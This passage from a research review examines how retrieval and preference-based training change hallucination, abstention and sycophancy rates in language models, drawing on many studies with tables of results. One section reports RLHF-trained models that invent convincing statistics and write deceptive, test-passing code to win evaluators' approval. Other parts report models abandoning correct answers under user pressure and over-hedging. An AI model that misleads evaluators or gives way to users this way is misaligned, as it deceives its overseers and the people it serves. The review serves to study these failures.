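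Irrelevant documents can also make a model abstain from questions it could otherwise answer. In *MuninAI* (2026), a test of a research assistant, adding a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts raised the abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9% in Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% in Qwen3.8. Both models scored worse than they did without documents. When the search missed the relevant paper, they relied only on the abstracts and concluded that the information was unavailable.

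Models also differ in how often they abstain when the documents do contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports rates of 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.5% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained correctly on every question whose documents contradicted each other, while many other models relied on one of the sources.

The wording of the conversation matters too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared prompts that came with the same kind of evidence. When the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, abstained 41.3 points more often if the user insisted on a claim. But the insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the increase may reflect that request as much as the insistence.

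### Missing and misleading passages

The experiments so far mostly concern documents that say too little. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing evidence with false evidence on the same questions. The August 2026 study used three small models with frozen parameters (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages, in four matched conditions:

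- supportive, with five slots holding passages that contain the answer
- degraded, with three such slots and two passages that were on topic but lacked the answer
- missing, with five on-topic passages that all lacked the answer
- misleading, with one passage edited to support a wrong answer and four that lacked any answer

In one misleading passage, for example, "Anne Archer" replaced the name of the singer Tami Lynn, and the rest of the text stayed the same. Only 532 of the 1,000 questions allowed such a clean substitution.

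When told to abstain if the context was not enough, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered that average only to 37.8%.

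Setiawan also had the models answer from memory and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one they gave using the passage. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but also cut the rate on supportive passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. Having a second model compare each passage with the answer from memory gave similar protection against misleading passages, with a higher answer rate on supportive ones (54.7%).

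It's debatable whether answering from the misleading passage is a failure of the models. The prompt told them to use only the provided context, and a fluent false passage counts as sufficient under the definition in *Sufficient Context*. The models also had little to check the passages against, since they could answer only 12% of these questions from memory. The result shows that an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking gives little protection against false evidence. Setiawan did not test large models.

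In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) used questions that a model already answers correctly without documents, so any new error must come from the text. They gave six open models two kinds of misleading passage. One was true but answered a slightly different question, for example by giving California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. The other was false, for example by giving the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015.

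The true but inapplicable passage switched 29.3% of correct answers to the wrong one, and the false passage switched 75.4%. Adding a passage with the right answer cut these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. The rate for the false passage was 38.1% when it came first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

Telling the models to use only applicable text roughly halved the errors caused by true but inapplicable passages, mainly because the models abstained more. It also lowered accuracy when the right passage was present. Inapplicable passages are probably a more common problem than false ones in ordinary use, because a search engine can return last year's price even when no one has written anything false.

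### Frontier models with search on and off

The strongest models do much better with search, but hard questions still leave many errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They asked the models to cite sources, then had an automatic judge sample claims from the answers and read the cited pages. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions in each response as a whole. Two leading models from late 2025 ran both with and without web search:

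| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal cases or Claude Opus 4.5 with programming. Outside programming, the rates count unsupported claims, including true statements with bad citations. A model without search has to cite from memory, so part of the improvement is better citation. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even with search, 51.6% and 29.5% of their claims were not supported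 by the cited source. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the search results, and much of the detail in research papers is in those files.

The gain is larger and easier to interpret for recent facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, got 23.3% of open questions right without search and 93.5% with it, not counting abstentions in the search test. Search also raised every tested model's accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points.

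Many of the remaining errors came from answering without opening a page. In August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although his successor had taken over five months earlier. In tests with a fixed set of search results, answers based only on the short extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

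Putting the right page directly in the prompt fixed most of these errors in some models but not in others. On about 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B went from endorsing 14 to none, while the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 16 to 8. In Qwen3-8B, the page raised the score of the player's new club, but in the failed cases the old club's score overtook it in the final layers.

The newest models seem better at using retrieved material. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents with charts and other visuals, compares answers from the exact pages needed with answers from three retrieved pages. When the three included every needed page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points. When a needed page was missing, they lost 35 to 39 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, both from 2025, lost 19.9 and 25.9 points even with every needed page, usually because they cited the right page but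 took the wrong value from it.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that six flagship models from 2026 lost 4.0 to 17.7 points of accuracy when the evidence was buried instead of clean. Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%.

A system can answer fewer questions correctly after a failed search than with no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) let six recent models search a document collection from which every supporting document had been removed. On average, the models answered 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. This score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, but the drop shows that the models failed to give correct answers they could have produced from memory.

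These experiments suggest that retrieval removes errors about facts the model lacks, leaves errors in reading and combining evidence, and introduces errors when a document is false or answers a slightly different question. Whether it reduces errors overall depends on how much the model already knows. Suppose a search finds the right page for 80 of every 100 questions and a page that answers a slightly different question for the other 20. Suppose also that the right page always produces the right answer, and that the other pages turn 29.3% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, as in *MisleadQA*. For a model that knows 60% of the answers, retrieval corrects 32 errors and introduces about 3.5. For one that knows 95%, it corrects 4 and introduces about 5.6.

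Searching only when necessary could avoid most of that harm, but the model has to recognise when a search is necessary. In *BlindToChange* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro ran no search on more than half of the questions in one of two categories about changes in the world. At high effort, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of those questions and was the most accurate model tested in that category.

### The missing half of the comparison

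Every model in these experiments had already been through post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and usually includes preference-based training. The experiments compare post-trained models with and without retrieved documents, which covers only half of the two-by-two design. They don't measure the effect of retrieval on models without post-training, so they can't show whether retrieval and post-training interact.

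The same gap makes it hard to explain why models abstain at such different rates. Post-training may be why Claude Sonnet 4 withholds answers four times as often as GPT-5 when the documents are adequate, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. Documents can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, but these experiments measured only answers to factual questions.

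The fine-tuning test on Mistral comes closest to varying both factors. It evaluates the original model with and without documents but the fine-tuned models only with documents, so it lacks one of the four conditions in a two-by-two design. The fine-tuning also trained the models to imitate reference answers, without using preferences, and started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

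## Experiments that change only preference-based training

Researchers ask a model the same questions before and after preference-based training, without retrieved documents or a search tool. The results depend heavily on which model they use as the starting point. Developers usually take a base model, which has had only pretraining, and train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they train it on preferences. Comparing the base model with the finished one therefore counts the effects of supervised fine-tuning as effects of preference-based training.

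### InstructGPT, stage by stage

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then applied RLHF using labellers' rankings of four to nine answers per prompt.

Labellers measured invented content on tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The results table that OpenAI published separates the training stages, with a rate of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT. On these figures, the supervised stage removed most of the invented content and RLHF brought some of it back, although OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow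 instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, credits this kind of improvement to training with human feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests at each stage. In the table, OpenAI's figures for invented content combine three model sizes, and the automatic test results below them are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. The last column shows the version they called InstructGPT, for which they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning to limit damage to other skills.

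| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | – | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity when told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity when told to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
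| SQuADv2 score | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The supervised model gave more true answers than GPT-3, but most of the additional ones were uninformative. RLHF produced nearly all the gain in answers that were both true and informative, though it apparently worsened another measure of truthfulness.

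Two details complicate the comparison on invented content. The supervised model had made sixteen passes over the example answers, whereas RLHF started from a separate version that had made two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The supervised model may also have written shorter answers. In a separate toxicity test, raters found the supervised model's text the least toxic but the poorest continuation of the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its responses may have been very short or degenerate.

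Longer answers are more likely to be marked wrong when a single invented claim is enough to count against an answer. If a model invents 2% of its claims, 7.8% of answers with four claims contain an invented one, compared with 16.6% of answers with nine. RLHF could therefore have doubled the share of answers with an invented claim just by making answers longer.

The SQuADv2 result is relevant to retrieval because the test asks a model to answer from a supplied passage or to reply that the passage lacks the answer. GPT-3 scored 64.3 before RLHF and 43.7 after, and mixing pretraining text into the training recovered most of the loss. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so wordier answers may explain part of the drop.

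Preference-based training can raise or lower harmful compliance, depending on what the labellers reward. InstructGPT complied with harmful instructions more than GPT-3 did. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more toxic when told to be biased. Labellers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the model learned to follow both kinds of instruction. OpenAI warned that such models may be easier to misuse, and that preventing this requires training them to refuse some instructions, which later developers did.

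Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the broader assumption that training on general-purpose preferences makes a model more trustworthy. They measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy, and found that RLHF often made the results worse. They also developed a way to estimate how much individual training examples contributed to each result, since a dataset that improves one measure may worsen another.

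### Accuracy and confidence

RLHF can change a model's answers without changing how much it knows. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after this training on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on the SAT mathematics test.

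The same training left GPT-4 less well calibrated, meaning its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely. It made about as many errors as before, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to them.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) tracks model confidence through the stages of training. The study covers 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers measured the model's lead, the log-odds of its chosen answer against the runner-up.

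Post-training multiplied the median lead by about two to twenty. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the finished models assigned their chosen answers a median probability of 0.89 to 1 but got only 57 to 71% of the questions right, within a few points of their base models. The lead grew with supervised fine-tuning and again with DPO, both in OLMo-2 and in Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. Preference-based training is therefore only partly responsible for the extra confidence.

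A larger lead makes any answer harder to change. A claim in the prompt that cuts the lead by three points overturns an answer that was ahead by two points but not one that was ahead by six. Yao and colleagues point out that this protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad advice. They did not test retrieved documents, but the same arithmetic would apply. If post-training increases a wrong answer's lead without increasing the weight the model gives to documents, a correct page will change the answer less often.

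### Approval without correctness

Labellers can reward only the qualities they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when errors are hard to spot. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. They also trained a coding model of similar size to write short programs.

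Both models went through supervised fine-tuning first, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

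Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. Under all three rewards, they approved outputs more often after training, although the outputs were barely more correct.

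| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They were still careful after RLHF, using the full three minutes for questions as they had before and spending slightly longer on programs.

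The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The coding model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed the tests evaluators wrote for them. These outputs count as both errors and misalignment, because they persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

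Wen and colleagues then ran the same kind of training with a correctness reward. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the preference reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiment used small models and gave evaluators little time, so the effect may differ in size in current systems. It also used a rule instead of human judgements for the programs, although the rule predicted evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did.

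### Where sycophancy enters

Yao and colleagues review earlier, conflicting findings on whether RLHF creates sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after instruction tuning. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found almost no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, and Blank and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to give way when a user challenges them grows mainly during preference-based training.

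Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the word covers two behaviours. One is deference to a claim that comes before the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is nearly always wrong.

Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four question sets, varying who made the claim and how forcefully. The direction was the same in the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the shift came from merely mentioning an option, since "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Post-training made the professor's and the user's claims much more influential in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the models built on Llama 3.1.

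The other behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test this way mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had been least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most certain of.

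This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, the supervised version showed it most often, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose after DPO and again in the final model. Preference-based training therefore had opposite effects in the two model families whose intermediate versions are available for testing.

Naming an alternative made models abandon correct answers more often than expressing doubt did. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong option, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12 to 52% of their answers. Most of the models switched almost as often when they were confident in their original answer as when they were unsure. Qwen2.5 was an exception. It switched on only about a quarter of the questions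 it was most confident about, and it switched less often than its base model did.

If some researchers measured deference and others measured giving way, that would explain much of the older disagreement, but not all of it. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge. The staging may therefore depend on the model or on how researchers hold a conversation with a base model, which has not learned to take turns. Yao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions with a single objection, and they did not test models that reason before they answer.

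### What preference data reward

If preference-based training makes a model more sycophantic, the preference data should favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement.

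In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

Some of this preference is harmless, because many of the users' claims were valid. The datasets differ most when the claims are invalid. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Training on Chatbot Arena and training on Community Alignment would therefore push a model in opposite directions on such claims.

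Shapira and colleagues showed in theory that strong optimisation can amplify a few agreeable replies with very high rewards, so small average gaps don't guarantee a small effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human preferences, so their audit can't measure how large the effect would be.

They did train a model on the scores of an AI judge, a common substitute for human labellers. They selected 20 values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a Claude model write two grading rubrics for each, one promoting the value and one promoting its opposite. The rubric promoting social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

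After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages under the promoting rubrics, 37.9% under a neutral rubric, and 36.9% under the opposites of the promoting rubrics. The gap between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000. For another 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The effects are small, but they come from changing only the rubric.

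Other rewards can reduce sycophancy substantially. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used neither preferences nor reference answers. They gave a model the same true/false question and user's opinion many times. Each time, the model answered and predicted what share of all the answers would be "true" and "false". An answer received a higher reward if it was more common than predicted. For example, if 60% of the answers were "false" and every prediction had been 40% "false", each "false" would receive log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and each "true" would receive about −0.4. A second part of the reward favoured accurate predictions.

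This training cut the share of answers that flipped under user pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correctness worked about as well. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward.

### Why the results differ

The mixed results on factual errors depend partly on what raters could check. A labeller has a fair chance of recognising that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and RLHF improved InstructGPT on questions of that kind. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to check an argument against a long passage, and their approval was a poor guide to correctness. But being able to check an answer is not enough if labellers prioritise something else. InstructGPT's labellers could compare a summary with its source, but they were told to put helpfulness first during training.

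Length has a similar effect. Singhal and colleagues (2023), cited by Wen and colleagues, trained a model on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The model earned more reward by writing longer answers of lower quality. If raters treat detail as a sign of quality, training will encourage extra claims, each of which may be wrong. The number of errors per answer would then rise even if the error rate per claim stayed the same.

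How training treats uncertainty also matters. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, but Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to reward humility. As a result, InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

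On TruthfulQA, prompting an RLHF model to abstain when uncertain reduced its false answers but also its useful ones. By default, the largest RLHF model without pretraining text gave true answers to 75.5% of questions, almost all of them informative. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 94.4% of its answers were true but only 58.8% were both true and informative. GPT-3 did worse with the same prompt, with 43.8% of its answers true and 24.2% both true and informative.

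Preference-based training is therefore better treated as several interventions that share a method. Researchers can run the same DPO algorithm on a dataset that rewards refusals, one that rewards agreement or one that rewards admissions of ignorance, and the resulting models may change in opposite directions. In a two-by-two experiment, the arm with training alone could have a higher or lower error rate than the arm with neither intervention. The interaction with retrieval may also have opposite signs for different training recipes, so researchers need to specify what the labellers saw and rewarded as well as which algorithm they used.

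## Experiments that cross retrieval with training

Few studies report all four arms of the two-by-two design. The most complete is TruthRL, the source of the three-valued correctness reward described earlier. Wei and colleagues trained two models in several ways and tested each version with and without retrieval, so readers can calculate the interaction between retrieval and each training method.

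### How TruthRL trains abstention

The two models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training used only CRAG questions. The tests used CRAG, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, which collects queries people typed into Google. For CRAG, the model had up to 50 stored web pages per question. For the other three, a search system picked passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers against reference answers.

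In both conditions, the prompt told all the models, even the untrained ones, to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. The version with documents added that the references might not help and that the models could also use their own knowledge.

The ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The binary reward differs only in giving −1 for an abstention. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so only the differences between rewards matter. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which affects the size of these changes but not their direction.

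Suppose a group has four answers, one of them an abstention. The table gives the result of the subtraction for three such groups.

| Answers in the group | Abstention, binary | Wrong answer, binary | Abstention, ternary | Wrong answer, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

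With the binary reward, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer. If no answer in the group is right, all of them get the same reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from. Apart from a slight pull back towards the starting model, training therefore makes abstention less likely on some questions and never makes it more likely. With the ternary reward, abstention becomes less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones and more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, as the break-even point worked out earlier implies.

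The results match this closely. Before training, both models abstained on 8 to 16% of questions, with or without documents. After training on the binary reward, Llama abstained on almost none and Qwen on at most 2%. After training on the ternary reward, Llama abstained on 48.5% without documents and 36.8% with them, and Qwen on 68.5% without and 47.8% with.

### The interaction in wrong answers

The 2026 conference version of TruthRL also includes an RLHF baseline. The table gives the hallucination rate, which here means the share of questions answered wrongly, averaged over the four question sets. As before, a negative interaction means that retrieval and training reinforce each other.

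| Training | Llama, no documents | Llama, documents | Interaction | Qwen, no documents | Qwen, documents | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 54.1% | | 61.4% | 46.5% | |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 49.6% | −9.2 | 62.5% | 45.6% | −2.0 |
| Binary reward | 63.3% | 47.7% | −16.6 | 70.6% | 50.1% | −5.6 |
| Ternary reward | 20.5% | 18.8% | −2.7 | 12.9% | 14.6% | +16.6 |

RLHF made Llama 4.7 points worse without documents and 4.5 points better with them. A developer who tested only one condition would have missed this reversal. Qwen shows the same pattern, but its interaction is about two points, a fifth the size of Llama's, and may well be noise because it combines the sampling errors of four rates.

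The ternary reward reduced errors far more than anything else in the table, but its interaction with documents had opposite signs in the two models. In Qwen, documents lowered the untrained model's error by 14.9 points and raised the trained model's by 1.7. This interaction is cancelling on any scale, because converting to odds or ratios cannot change the direction of either effect. In Llama, documents raised the untrained model's error by one point and lowered the trained model's by 1.7.

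With the ternary reward, the interaction for Qwen was between +15.1 and +18.3 on every question set. For Llama, it was +4.1 on CRAG, +0.9 on HotpotQA, −7.5 on Natural Questions and −8.4 on MuSiQue, so the average of −2.7 describes none of the four sets well. MuSiQue lowers the average mostly because documents raised the untrained Llama's errors there from 64.7% to 73.0%, while its correct answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%.

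### Correct answers and abstentions

For correct answers, a positive interaction means that the two interventions reinforce each other. All the interactions are positive, and they are larger for Llama.

| Training | Llama, no documents | Llama, documents | Interaction | Qwen, no documents | Qwen, documents | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 37.7% | | 22.7% | 38.6% | |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 52.2% | +9.9 | 28.6% | 47.9% | +3.4 |
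| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 44.4% | +7.8 | 18.6% | 37.6% | +3.1 |

For Qwen with the ternary reward, documents and training offset each other on wrong answers and reinforce each other on correct ones. Both can be true because the model can also abstain. Every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so the interactions for the three must add up to zero. Documents lowered the untrained Qwen's abstention rate by about one point and the trained Qwen's by about 21. Of those 21 points, 19 became correct answers and fewer than two became wrong answers. The threshold model predicts this pattern.

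Among the questions the model chose to answer, documents lowered the error rate from 41% to 28% for the trained Qwen and from 73% to 55% for the untrained one. But the trained version's total number of errors rose slightly, so documents reduced errors per question asked only for the untrained version.

Wei and colleagues summarize their results with a truthfulness score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. On this score, training with the ternary reward increases the benefit of retrieval for Llama (interaction +10.6) and reduces it for Qwen (interaction −13.4).

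Abstention also explains much of the binary reward's strong interaction in Llama. Documents reduced the untrained Llama's abstentions by 6.6 points, which offset its gain in accuracy, so its errors didn't fall. The binary-trained Llama already never abstained without documents, so adding them couldn't reduce its abstentions. Of the 16.6 points of interaction in errors, 9.9 come from extra correct answers and 6.7 from this difference in abstention.

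Results from the study's other training methods support this reading. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers uses neither rewards nor preferences, yet its interactions in errors were −17.3 for Llama and −4.7 for Qwen, close to those of the binary reward. Like the binary reward, it trains the model to answer every time. R-Tuning, by contrast, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has repeatedly failed. Its interactions were +14.3 for Llama and +39.2 for Qwen. The R-Tuned Qwen abstained on 79% of questions without documents and 27% with them.

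TruthRL mostly did not confirm the earlier worry that unhelpful passages could make a model confident enough to override its learned caution. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost every method failed even with documents, the ternary-trained Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the binary-trained version was wrong on nearly all of them. However, the documents were ordinary search results, with no false passages planted in them.

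Besides making Llama more cautious, the ternary reward seems to have improved how it uses documents. Training lowered its accuracy by about one point without documents but raised it by 6.7 points with them. On comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, errors with documents fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop in errors must have come from more correct answers.

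### Which model counts as untrained

Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL reduces hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure is in percentage points and comes from Llama with documents, which has a hallucination rate of 47.7% with the binary reward and 18.8% with the ternary reward. Without documents, the difference is 42.8 points. The ternary reward's interaction with retrieval in Llama is therefore +13.9 points relative to the binary-trained model, compared with −2.7 relative to the untrained model. For Qwen, the corresponding figures are +22.2 and +16.6.

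Both starting points are valid. One is for testing the effect of adding this training to an existing assistant, and the other is for testing the effect of replacing a reward that encourages guessing. Anyone who claims that training and retrieval "reinforce each other" therefore has to specify what the training is being compared with.

"Untrained" is also imprecise, since both models are Instruct versions that had already been post-trained. The experiment measures only how retrieval interacts with the training that Wei and colleagues added.

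The extra training has less effect in stronger models. With documents, the ternary reward lowered the error rate on CRAG by 24.1 points in Llama 8B, but by 8.9 points in Qwen2.5-32B, whose error rate started at 27.1%. The 32B model has no matching results without documents, so we don't know how retrieval and training interact in it. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these, and I don't expect the interactions found in 7B and 8B models to be the same size in them.

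### Two gaps in the description of the training

Wei and colleagues don't say who or what made the preference judgements for their RLHF baseline, or whether those judgements were about correctness or general quality. The preference pairs in their DPO experiments were based on correctness. If the RLHF preferences were too, the RLHF row of the table is another test of a correctness reward. If they came from labellers or a general-purpose reward model, it is the only row that tests preference-based training in the ordinary sense. In either case, the effects of RLHF were small, less than five points in each condition, and they changed sign when documents were added.

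They also don't say whether they trained a separate model for each retrieval setting, though one passage hints that they did. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy when the model answered without documents, and they suggest this is because it trains the model on answers it doesn't know. That explanation fits a model trained on questions alone better than one trained with the relevant pages provided.

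If separate models were trained with and without documents, the interactions in the tables combine two changes, because the combined system had documents in both training and testing. This matters most for abstention. Documents make correct answers more common in each group that GRPO samples, so training pushes the model towards answering, whereas the same reward without documents pushes it towards abstaining. Part of the drop in Qwen's abstention, from 68.5% to 47.8%, could then come from training with documents rather than from having them during the test.

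A developer could still use the figures to see which complete system makes the fewest errors, but not to learn how switching search on or off affects a model that is already trained. Measuring that effect takes six arms: an untrained model, a model trained without documents and a model trained with them, each tested with and without search.

If Wei and colleagues instead trained one model and used it throughout, its training may have included only one of the two kinds of prompt. In that case, the interaction partly measures how well the training carried over to the other kind.

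The DPO results have a more basic limitation, since they cover only the condition with documents. A single round of DPO lowered Llama's average error rate from 54.1% to 51.1%. Further rounds, each using new pairs from the latest model, lowered it to 31.7% by the third round, but the fourth raised it to 42.8%. The amount of training can therefore matter as much as the method, and an interaction measured after three rounds might be quite different after four.

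### Adding documents one at a time

Most experiments test retrieval only as on or off. In *RIMS*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied the number of retrieved documents from zero to ten, which shows the number at which training starts to have an effect.

RIMS is a form of preference-based training for small models that answer from retrieved text. To make a preferred answer, the researchers give the model a question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and ask it to reason step by step. They keep the result only if its final answer matches the correct one. To make the rejected answer, they give the model the same question and documents but not the correct answer.

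Repeating this gives several preferred and several rejected answers per question. An earlier method, RoseRAG, trained only on the hardest pair, made up of the preferred answer that the model found least likely and the rejected answer that it found most likely. RIMS uses all of them through a smooth version of the maximum,

LSE(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/τ) × log(e^(τx₁) + … + e^(τxₙ))

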